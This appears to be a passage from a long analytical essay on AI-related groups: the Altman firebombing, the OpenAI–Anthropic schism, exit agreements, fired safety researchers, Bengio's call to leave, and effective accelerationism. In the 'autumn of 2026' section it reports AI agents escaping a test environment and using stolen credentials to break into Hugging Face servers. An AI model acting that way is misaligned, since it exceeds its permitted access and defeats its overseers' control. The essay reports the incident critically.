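The Zizians match these conditions fairly well. They had isolated themselves, and several saw themselves as widely persecuted. The Independent reported that at a hearing in April 2025, Leatham accused the court of running a conversion therapy program and shouted that any death in custody would be murder. Zajko has claimed that police arrested the group in Maryland to stop it from clearing Youngblut. The conflict also grew in steps, from a protest to a police raid, a missed court date, an eviction and the killing of a witness.

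But in Hall's theory, opponents put increasing pressure on a group, whereas the authorities repeatedly let members of this group go. Read relays an account that police met LaSota at Lind's property in 2022, when she was wanted for skipping bail, and did not arrest her. Pennsylvania officers briefly held Zajko a few weeks after her parents died and released her without charges. The Zajkos' deaths fit the theory worst because, if the prosecutors are right, the last thing that provoked their daughter was an apology from them.

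### The attack on Altman's house

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say that he threatened to burn the building down and kill everyone inside, and that he carried a document listing AI executives and their addresses.

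No one has identified a closed group that Moreno-Gama belonged to. He had written online about death, destiny and the risk of extinction from AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that he had posted 34 messages over a couple of years in the public chat of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. His username, "Butlerian Jihadist", came from the crusade against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

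He pleaded not guilty to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, and also faces federal explosives and firearms charges. In June police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout, and who they thought might be an accomplice (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy. In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. He had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but the defense was not seeking that for now (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19.

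Research on closed groups explains little about such a case, because Moreno-Gama had no leader to obey or housemates to lose. People can take part in a public chat with almost no commitment, so its moderators may know very little about them. If he was psychotic, his illness may explain more than anything he read, though it would not explain why he fixed on AI executives.

### Does talk of extinction radicalize people?

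Transformer acknowledges that the warning could lead to violence. A young man who believes that superintelligence will kill everyone might think that burning down a company's headquarters is the lesser evil. Some advocates have come close to encouraging such violence. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after little more than two weeks. Clips had surfaced in which he called burning down the laboratories the "proper reaction" to the AI race. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

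To get from a warning of extinction to arson, a person must also believe that arson would help. Several companies in more than one country are building advanced AI, and a fire at one would not stop the rest. Under the escalation rule, by contrast, a believer must fight back whether or not fighting will achieve anything. Advocates who warn of extinction can therefore reject violence without weakening their warning, and they have good reason to do so often, since a frightened reader may not realize alone that violence would not help.

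Transformer also argues that organized politics gives anger an outlet. Climate activists spent decades telling the public that the stakes were existential, and oil executives did not face the violence one would expect if such messages reliably radicalized people. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because few climate scientists say that everyone will probably die within ten years, and a person who believes that has less patience for elections. The AI movement also has much less organized politics. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

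Moreno-Gama's case supports neither side strongly. He had found an organization that offered lawful protest, and prosecutors say he attacked anyway, but 34 messages hardly amount to taking part in a movement. It is also hard to establish what causes rare events. If a warning reached ten million people and led one in five million of them to commit an attack, it would cause two attacks, yet a survey of its audience would find almost nobody radicalized.

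The online reaction to the attack suggests that fear of extinction is only one source of the anger. People in AI safety quickly condemned the attack. Many of those who celebrated it were from outside the field, some posting under their full names, and the journalist Brian Merchant traced the sentiment to resentment of billionaires who answer to almost nobody. If Merchant is right, much of that anger would remain even if people toned down their talk of extinction.

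## OpenAI and Anthropic: splits, exit costs and dissent

LaSota's circle had no money to set up a rival when it broke with MIRI and CFAR, but dissidents at OpenAI had the backing of investors. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Some of its senior staff decided they could pursue that mission better elsewhere and left to found Anthropic, which is now one of OpenAI's main competitors. Most employees of both companies have homes, friends and bank accounts that their employer doesn't control. But like members of much smaller groups, many believe their work may decide humanity's future, and some have a great deal to lose by leaving.

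### Founders who talk about religion

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, a history of OpenAI, opens with a remark by Altman that May also quotes in Canopy Forum. Altman wrote that the most successful founders want to create "something closer to a religion", and that a company turns out to be the easiest way to do it. In 2023, The Atlantic reported two events that Kanter would have classified as communion. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was its chief scientist at the time, led colleagues in chanting "Feel the AGI" at a party, and at a retreat for the company's leaders he burned a wooden effigy that represented an AI with the wrong goals.

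These anecdotes are weak evidence. Altman wrote his remark in 2013, before OpenAI existed, and it was about founders in general. Chanting isn't specific to AI companies either, since sales teams also do it. In *Work Pray Code* (2022), which May discusses, the sociologist Carolyn Chen found that work had replaced religious community for many people in Silicon Valley, and that ordinary companies used religious trappings to get more work out of their employees for the same pay.

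May thinks the AI companies differ from the ones Chen studied because they also have a coherent ideology. OpenAI's 2018 charter offers some support for this. In it, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Few companies put such a promise in writing, and it gave employees a text they could use against their own leaders. It also implied that someone would have to judge which rivals shared OpenAI's values. OpenAI has never treated Anthropic as a project it should stop competing with.

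### The founders of Anthropic leave

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in December 2020 with several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. According to 10News, the founders cited concerns about governance. Amodei has denied the common story that they left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, and has said it is unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. His explanation is milder than the usual charge in a schism, that the parent organization has betrayed its values. But Huamani (2026) observes in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Anthropic has presented itself ever since as the more responsible company, which amounts to a claim on the original mission.

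The people who left already had close ties. They included Amodei's sister Daniela, several people who had worked with him on the language model GPT-3, and Jack Clark, the policy director who had welcomed MIRI's experiment with secrecy. Stark and Bainbridge would have expected the split to follow such ties.

Anthropic's founders could not take OpenAI's models or computers with them, but like the faction that left Zachary's karate club with its instructor, they had the people with the expertise. Jaan Tallinn, the early backer of Leverage and a donor already worried about AI, led a first investment of $124 million in 2021, which was enough to rent computers and hire. Google and Amazon, which wanted a return and a customer for their data centers, later supplied far more money and computing power.

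Two AI companies that both fear the technology may make it arrive sooner, because each has a reason to stay ahead of the other. Shaya Zarkesh, who had led Anthropic's research infrastructure team, made this case in an open letter to former colleagues on December 1, 2026. As summarized by Faisal (2026) in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, Zarkesh argues that Anthropic believes it must lead in capabilities because no other laboratory will take the right precautions, and that this belief has accelerated the race and made cooperation harder. Nobody can measure how much of the race is Anthropic's doing, since OpenAI and Google had commercial reasons to hurry anyway. But the same reasoning applies to any breakaway group that builds the thing it fears, since the less it trusts its parent organization, the faster it will think it has to go.

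### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the mission rather than to investors. Sutskever, the policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and the effective altruist leader Tasha McCauley voted for the dismissal. Their four votes, out of six members, were enough to remove him under the company's rules.

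Hundreds of OpenAI employees protested Altman's dismissal by posting the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and more than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board brought him back and then resigned. Sutskever signed too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Within five days Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all left the board, and Lawfare notes that the safety-focused members were the ones who ultimately lost their positions.

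Both the board and the staff claimed to be serving OpenAI's mission. According to the staff letter, the board had told the company's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The staff quoted this as proof that the board was unfit. The position is defensible under the charter, because OpenAI's stated purpose was to benefit humanity and the company was only a means to that.

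The board had the legal authority to remove Altman but little other support. Three of the four members who voted against him did not work at OpenAI, and the fourth, who had a following among the staff, changed his mind within three days. The board also reportedly asked Dario Amodei to replace Altman and merge the two companies. Amodei declined, but had he agreed, the dissidents who left OpenAI in the 2020 split would have ended up in charge of both companies.

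Weber's account of authority fits these events well, since the staff's recognition of Altman counted for more than the board's legal power. But the letter can't show how much of that recognition was personal. Nine in ten employees signed it, and some may have signed out of anxiety or prudence rather than devotion to Altman. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Employees could also see which of their colleagues had signed.

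The defeated side left over the following year, mostly one at a time. Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had gone by August 2024. Sutskever founded his own company. John Schulman, another co-founder, and Jan Leike, who wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", both moved to Anthropic. They did not need to raise money for a new organization because the earlier split had already created Anthropic. Other former employees continued to defend OpenAI's original mission from outside the company. Goldman, in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reports that they called OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company a "palpable threat" to that mission.

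### The price of leaving

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company or disclose that the agreements existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign although he believed it would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

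OpenAI replied that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, but Vox then published company documents that contained it and bore his signature. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office that summer, a group of US senators cited the documents and asked OpenAI about its policies against retaliation.

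OpenAI had probably never taken anyone's shares, but this proves little, because a company doesn't need to carry out a threat that works. Leverage's exit agreement was far weaker because no money depended on it.

Unvested shares are a mild version of what Kanter called investment, since an employee who quits gives up a future gain. OpenAI's clause was harsher because it concerned something employees already owned. They could still join a competitor the next day and keep everything if they stayed quiet. OpenAI was therefore using investment to control what former employees said, not to retain members as the communes Kanter studied did.

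OpenAI also had power over its former staff because shares in a private company are hard to sell except in sales that the company arranges. People who had left worried that OpenAI would exclude them from these sales. A stock market listing removes that worry. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and was valued at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026).

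A stock market listing affects employees differently depending on when they joined. Take two hypothetical engineers who each have a grant of $6 million in shares. The first has vested all of hers, so the listing makes it easier for her to leave. Once any initial ban on selling ends, she can sell on the open market, quit and say what she likes. The second joined recently, and his shares vest over the next three years. Each year he stays is worth $2 million to him on top of his salary, and he can now see from the share price exactly how much he would lose by quitting on principle. The listing also gives both of them a financial reason, for as long as they hold the shares, to hope that the public doesn't become alarmed.

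Jacob Coxon, a researcher, gave up his equity by resigning from Anthropic before the listing, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He had been there four months, and employees have to stay six months before any shares vest. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which he criticized in the same post. Both resigning and criticizing OpenAI went against his financial interest, which makes his statement hard to dismiss as marketing but doesn't make his forecast any more accurate.

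### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of such choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who think an organization is getting worse can leave ("exit") or stay and complain ("voice"). Loyalty is an attachment to the organization that delays exit and so gives complaints a chance to work.

Hirschman's starting point was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from trucks that economists would expect to force an improvement. The customers who cared most about quality switched to trucks, so the railway lost the people who would have complained loudest. Rationalists call a version of this idea evaporative cooling. OpenAI's internal critics have sometimes left for Anthropic in the same way.

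Hirschman also saw that exit works differently when an organization can harm people who have left it. A parent who moves a child out of a bad school still lives among its graduates. Similarly, a researcher who quits an AI laboratory may still be affected by its systems. People in these positions may stay to prevent something worse. The worse they expect things to get, the stronger that reason seems, so they may never find the right time to leave.

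Benton (2026) describes something close to this in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. Many of his colleagues were terrified of the systems they were building. They felt that if their company stopped, less conscientious people would take its place, and that if it continued, they might take part in enormous harm. Coxon told *Time* that there was an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people put their heads down and tried to make their own work as safe as possible.

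Still, these companies tolerate a good deal of dissent. Evan Hubinger, Benton's former manager at Anthropic, says publicly that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon's post. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". In Black Lotus, by contrast, a member who said anything comparable about the camp would have had to discuss it at length with Brent Dill.

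But warning about AI in general is fairly safe dissent at a company whose chief executive does the same. Criticizing a particular decision, or giving outsiders the details they need to judge one, is a better test of whether the company tolerates dissent. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter, described in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), that asked AI companies to support "a culture of open criticism". Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories called OpenAI reckless but offered few details. The signatories blamed their confidentiality agreements, which may well be the reason, but readers could not tell whether they had any details to withhold.

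### The autumn of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced, about a week apart, that their models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

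Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a post reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight.

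His account to Axios was narrower. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to make people cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. This is only his impression, but it may be more useful to an outsider than his forecast, because he had seen both companies from the inside. It is also consistent with Zarkesh's letter, though two people who quit the same company within weeks of each other are not a random sample of its staff.

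He was not the first senior person to leave Anthropic that year. Mrinank Sharma, its head of safeguards research, had resigned in February and suggested that it had become hard to ensure the organization's principles guided its actions. At OpenAI, David Robinson, who had led the writing of its safety reports, quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and does slow down when needed, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026).

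Around the same time, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang co-led a program on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They give their side in the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to OpenAI's oversight bodies.

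Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports the reasons that three fired safety team members say they were given. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although communicating with METR was his job. Wang said the stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and, when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, had reported it within minutes. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable by humans, and said he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

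OpenAI says the three broke its trust, but it did not specify what they did. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), it said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Forlini there had been a pattern of misconduct. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it denied that the firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out".

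The two sides disagree most directly about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that the company was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the policies or the evidence, which employers often have legal reasons to keep private. Both accounts could be partly true if the three broke a rule that OpenAI enforces more strictly when the information goes to people who might criticize it.

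There is a precedent from 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* notes that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever. Aschenbrenner later said that the alleged leak was a document he had sent to outside researchers for feedback after checking it for anything sensitive. Balesni's account, two years later, is much the same. Either OpenAI punishes ordinary scientific contact with outsiders, or safety researchers tend to be too confident about what is harmless to share.

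Whoever is right, cautious employees will avoid METR altogether if nobody can say what the three did wrong. The three say this is already happening. No current OpenAI employee has confirmed it under their own name, but employees who are afraid to speak wouldn't do so.

Their letter is also a good example of loyalty in Hirschman's sense. They write that OpenAI "was much more than a job" and that its mission had been central to their lives. They ask the company to keep its promises on outside auditors, and they end by saying that OpenAI is nothing without its people, the sentence staff posted in 2023 to bring Altman back.

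### Bengio's call to leave

On October 8, the day the three published their letter, Yoshua Bengio asked researchers who care about safety to quit. Bengio, who helped develop deep learning, the method behind current AI, addressed the people he had trained and those who had trained on his work. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he admits that he once minimized the risks himself, believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He grants that there are real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources. But he argues that safety teams are not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with their employers' main goal of releasing the next model.

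He also has jobs to offer at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. It had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany, and he says it needs people. This gives him an interest in the outcome, but it also makes leaving easier by giving people somewhere to go.

Hirschman's railway example suggests a reply to Bengio's advice to leave, which is that departures can make the next reckless release easier. Suppose 200 of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers would object to a reckless release. If half of those objectors leave and only one in 20 of their replacements would object, the number of objectors falls from 200 to 105.

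The laboratory has lost little dissent if the 100 were working without raising objections, as Coxon describes, but a lot if they were doing what Korbak did. He investigated why OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor, and METR needed someone like him inside the company to talk to. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had led a research team at Open Philanthropy, also chose to work from inside a laboratory, but in a different role. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI system Claude.

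Bengio's argument is therefore more convincing for some researchers than for others. When people who make models more capable leave, as Coxon did, the race may slow a little and the company loses few of its internal checks. When safety researchers leave, the company can continue at the same speed with less oversight, unless they move somewhere that can still scrutinize it from outside, as Benton did by joining METR. Bengio addresses his call to people who prioritize safety, who are probably overrepresented among safety researchers.

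Resigning can also be a way to voice dissent. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post, partly because the companies' own chief executives called for a slowdown. But if many more people resign, their posts will not each get 100 million views. The strongest evidence that staff can change a laboratory's course is still from November 2023, when OpenAI staff reversed a board decision in five days. They acted together, had another employer waiting, and had not yet left. The 394 people who signed OpenAI's petition might accomplish more by jointly threatening to resign over a specific demand than by leaving one at a time. No group of safety researchers has yet tried this, and the companies might refuse the demand to see whether they would really resign.

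### Which studies researchers start

Most researchers with doubts neither resign nor organize. They keep working, and the company decides how much of their work to publish. DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what staff could publish around 2022, as they turned to commercial products, according to Transformer. A former OpenAI employee called the review process there an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed papers for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right. He said this affected which projects people took on, because few want to spend months on something they may not be able to publish. Another former researcher said there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides.

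Transformer does not name either of them, but others have made similar criticisms on the record. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate. Tom Cunningham, an economist, wrote in a farewell message that his team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. Windows Central, summarizing a report by *WIRED*, says that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, rejected the charge in an internal memo. All of these critics had left or were leaving, and researchers who find the review reasonable have less reason to talk to a journalist. Some review is necessary, since a paper can reveal a security weakness as well as embarrass the company.

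OpenAI and Anthropic do publish bad news. They announced the summer's break-ins, though at least one had an outside victim who might have disclosed it first. Pachocki's essay is better evidence of openness, because nobody would have noticed if he had not written it. But a chief scientist may have more freedom to speak than a junior researcher.

The effect on which studies people start is the hardest part to detect. Suppose a team has 40 ideas for studies, 20 likely to produce reassuring results and 20 likely to produce alarming ones. Reviewers approve 90% of the reassuring papers and half of the alarming ones, so the public sees 18 reassuring papers and ten alarming ones. Then the researchers learn what to expect and drop half of the alarming studies before they begin, so the public sees only five alarming papers. An auditor who went through the rejected papers would find five alarming ones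 instead of ten, and might conclude that the reviewers had become more lenient.

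## Effective accelerationism: a loose online movement

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) consists of people who post online in favor of building AI faster, along with some rich investors who agree with them. It has no payroll, and no member holds shares that a leader could take away. Any account of how its members behave is tentative, because there is much less evidence about them than about the safety community. Effective altruists answer surveys about their beliefs, and rationalists have argued publicly about their own failings for years. The evidence on e/acc is limited to a few founding posts, some magazine profiles and an informal Twitter poll, in which adherents split about evenly between left and right.

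### From a joke to a manifesto

A Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos, after the founder of Amazon, announced the movement in May 2022. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, he later admitted that the announcement was partly a "shitpost", and several readers had replied to ask what e/acc was. He and a co-author explained it more fully that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points about physics, evolution and capitalism.

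The movement grew once it had calls for a slowdown to oppose. ChatGPT made AI famous in late 2022, and in March 2023 more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems for at least six months. Technologists who found the proposal timid began adding "e/acc" to their display names. They included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the startup program Y Combinator.

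Andreessen published his own manifesto in October 2023. As the technology critic Molly White summarizes it in *Effective obfuscation* (Citation Needed), he described a "techno-capital machine" that will carry humanity upward if nobody restrains it. He also argued that people who slow AI down are no better than murderers, because AI could save lives.

That accusation depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose a million people would die because a one-year delay held back new medicines. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. Someone who thinks the danger is practically zero will count only the million deaths. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, the philosopher Émile Torres quotes Jezos putting the probability of an AI catastrophe at "zero or near zero",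 and most of the case for haste depends on that estimate.

By then Andreessen had called Jezos a "patron saint of techno-optimism", and Elon Musk had praised his memes. On December 1, 2023, the Forbes article *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023) revealed that he was Guillaume Verdon, a former Google engineer. Sympathizers were furious. Pirate Wires complained that Forbes had named him against his wishes and published an interview he gave under extreme emotional duress. But readers also learned that Verdon, who had championed faster AI anonymously, had founded Extropic, a startup that makes AI hardware.

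### The argument from physics

The creed starts from thermodynamics. Living things take in usable energy, such as sunlight or food, and turn it into waste heat, which increases entropy, roughly the disorder of the universe. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself in ways that absorb and disperse more of it, a process called dissipative adaptation. Verdon and his co-author conclude that the universe exponentially favors futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into entropy. In their view, life spread because it does this well, and intelligence developed because it helps life find more energy. They see companies and states as larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that distributes those resources. A civilization spread across the stars would capture far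 more energy, so e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" and speed up this process.

The word "exponentially" comes from a real result, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. A process that produces ten units of entropy, measured in units of Boltzmann's constant, is about 22,000 times as likely as the same process running backwards. For a whole egg, the ratio is so large that nobody ever sees one unscramble. But the theorem compares a process only with its own reverse, so it doesn't rank different futures by how much entropy they produce. Which future comes about also depends on how easily matter can get there. A wooden table would produce a lot of entropy by burning, yet it can stand in air for centuries because nothing sets it alight. And if the universe simply favored whatever disperses energy fastest, it would favor forest fires over forests. Torres adds that England's theory is speculative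 and that England does not extend it to economics.

Even if the physics were right, it would not establish what anyone should do. A reader of the *Notes* compared the argument to a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil. The argument also needs the premise that whatever physics favors is good, or that using more energy is good, and few people would accept either premise from the doctor.

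Accelerationists could choose a better premise, that more conscious life is good. The *Notes* speak of carrying "the light of consciousness" to the stars, without favoring biological bodies. Many people in AI safety would accept that premise too. The dispute would then be about whether haste endangers conscious life, which thermodynamics can't settle. Even a completely successful acceleration could fill the galaxy with machines that feel nothing. Verdon and his co-author reply that unconscious "zombie" machines would lose out to conscious ones, but they give no evidence.

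The movement's economic argument is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the physics. The argument is that regulators work from crude models of a complicated economy, information gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy, and corruption at the top affects everyone below. Markets, by contrast, try many things at once. The *Notes* cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more fitness varies among its members.

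Variety helps because selection discards the failures and the rest carry on. If 100 companies each run an experiment with a 1% chance of ruining the company, about one of them fails and the others learn from it. If each experiment has a 1% chance of ruining everyone, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. The two sides disagree about whether an AI accident would ruin only the company responsible or everyone.

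### The defenders' case

The New Atlantis presents e/acc as an overdue corrective. In its account, many technologists lost confidence in their work after 2016, when the public turned against the technology industry. Safety advocates then persuaded some of them to fear AI before it had done any demonstrable harm. This was historically unusual, because the people who build a new technology normally advocate for it. On this view, Silicon Valley had become a monoculture and needed people willing to say that building things is good and that we learn about new technology mainly by using it.

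The founders also reject the charge that they don't care about safety. Bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, wrote that e/acc values "reliability engineering" and objects to using fear as the main guide to innovation.

The safety field selects for worry, so its members may not notice when they have become too worried. A rival group that selects for optimism has a motive to look for the objections they missed. But combining two groups selected for their conclusions doesn't produce an unbiased answer. The rivalry corrects errors only if the two sides examine each other's arguments, and mockery makes that less likely. Fortune (2023) quotes the columnist Ezra Klein, who warned that treating so much of society with contempt would turn people against the politics of growth.

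### An audience with a few very rich members

Stark and Bainbridge sorted new religious groups by how organized they are. They used "cult" for any group whose beliefs are new to its society, without implying abuse. An audience cult has hardly any organization, and its followers take in the ideas through books, lectures or broadcasts, as most people who read horoscopes do. In a client cult, a practitioner serves individuals, as a healer or therapist would. The coaches who came out of Leverage's psychology program are closer to this type. A cult movement is a full organization that tries to meet all its members' religious needs and usually expects them to give up other faiths. Groups can change type, as Scientology did when it started out selling a therapy and later became a church.

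Among these types, e/acc comes closest to an audience cult. Its followers read posts and listen to live audio discussions on Twitter, but they also reply and make memes, which horoscope readers seldom do. Recruits to most groups need a reason to join, but in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a veteran of the mailing lists where people discussed mind uploading and space settlement decades ago describes looking for reasons not to call himself an e/acc and finding none.

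E/acc scores low on most of the signs listed earlier. Members don't have to live together, hand over money or confess anything, and Verdon has no way to expel anybody. A discontented faction doesn't need a funder to split off either, because it can change a letter in the name. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, promotes "d/acc", which favors speeding up defensive technologies. So many variants appeared that one user called the labels "pronouns for tech people", and another, quoted by Studio Dirt, dared people to name ten.

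Effective accelerationism (e/acc) shows strong hostility to outsiders. The Independent summed up its recruitment pitch as a question about whose side you are on. Members call opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. The New Atlantis, though sympathetic, concedes that the movement is clearer about what it opposes than what it supports.

*the slow death of the accelerationist*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, calls e/acc "for the most part, dead" and suggests that believing in AI's importance stopped being distinctive once everybody believed in it. A commenter thinks the movement faded because it got the unregulated industry it wanted after attaching itself to Donald Trump's politics. These are impressions from a rival community's forum, and nobody has counted the posts or profiles. They do fit Stark and Bainbridge's audience type, which can disperse easily because it has no building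 or payroll to keep it together when interest fades.

### "Not a cult"

Jezos has described e/acc on Twitter as "a meta-religion", "a form of spirituality", "a memetic optimism virus" and "not a cult". He told Baker-White that anyone creating an ideology in the age of social media has to design it to go viral. These joking descriptions are therefore better evidence of how he promotes the movement than of what its members believe. The founding text is more revealing because it seems serious, and it refers to "having faith" in the process of adaptation. Geraci found that the robotics books expressed much the same faith.

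The press also used the word. In October 2023 The Information published an article on e/acc by Margaux MacColl titled "It's a cult", which became the basis of an episode of Rocketship's podcast *e/acc* (2023). The word is not very informative, because people on all sides of the AI debate use it about one another. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, applies it to the belief, now common among investors, that superintelligence is near and worth almost any expense. On the day of the attack on Sam Altman's house, Andreessen called people who warn of extinction an "apocalypse cult" and posted a photograph of Charles Manson. Most readers would take "cult" to mean a group that isolates its members or punishes them for leaving, and nobody has reported that e/acc does either.

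### Leading the Future

In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums). They want light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. The network told NOTUS that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported a claim of more than $140 million by April.

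The disclosed sums are smaller. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker that White runs, counts $80.8 million raised and $37.6 million spent across 50 races. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors and may account for part of the difference. About $75 million of the disclosed money came from Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife Anna.

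The spending achieved little in the November 2026 midterm elections. The network's largest target was Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety.

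Leading the Future then put $4.8 million behind a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis published days before the vote, found that only 5% of the direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. Even Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Klein might see the results as confirming his warning, but voters were angry about data centers and jobs, and most had probably never heard of e/acc.

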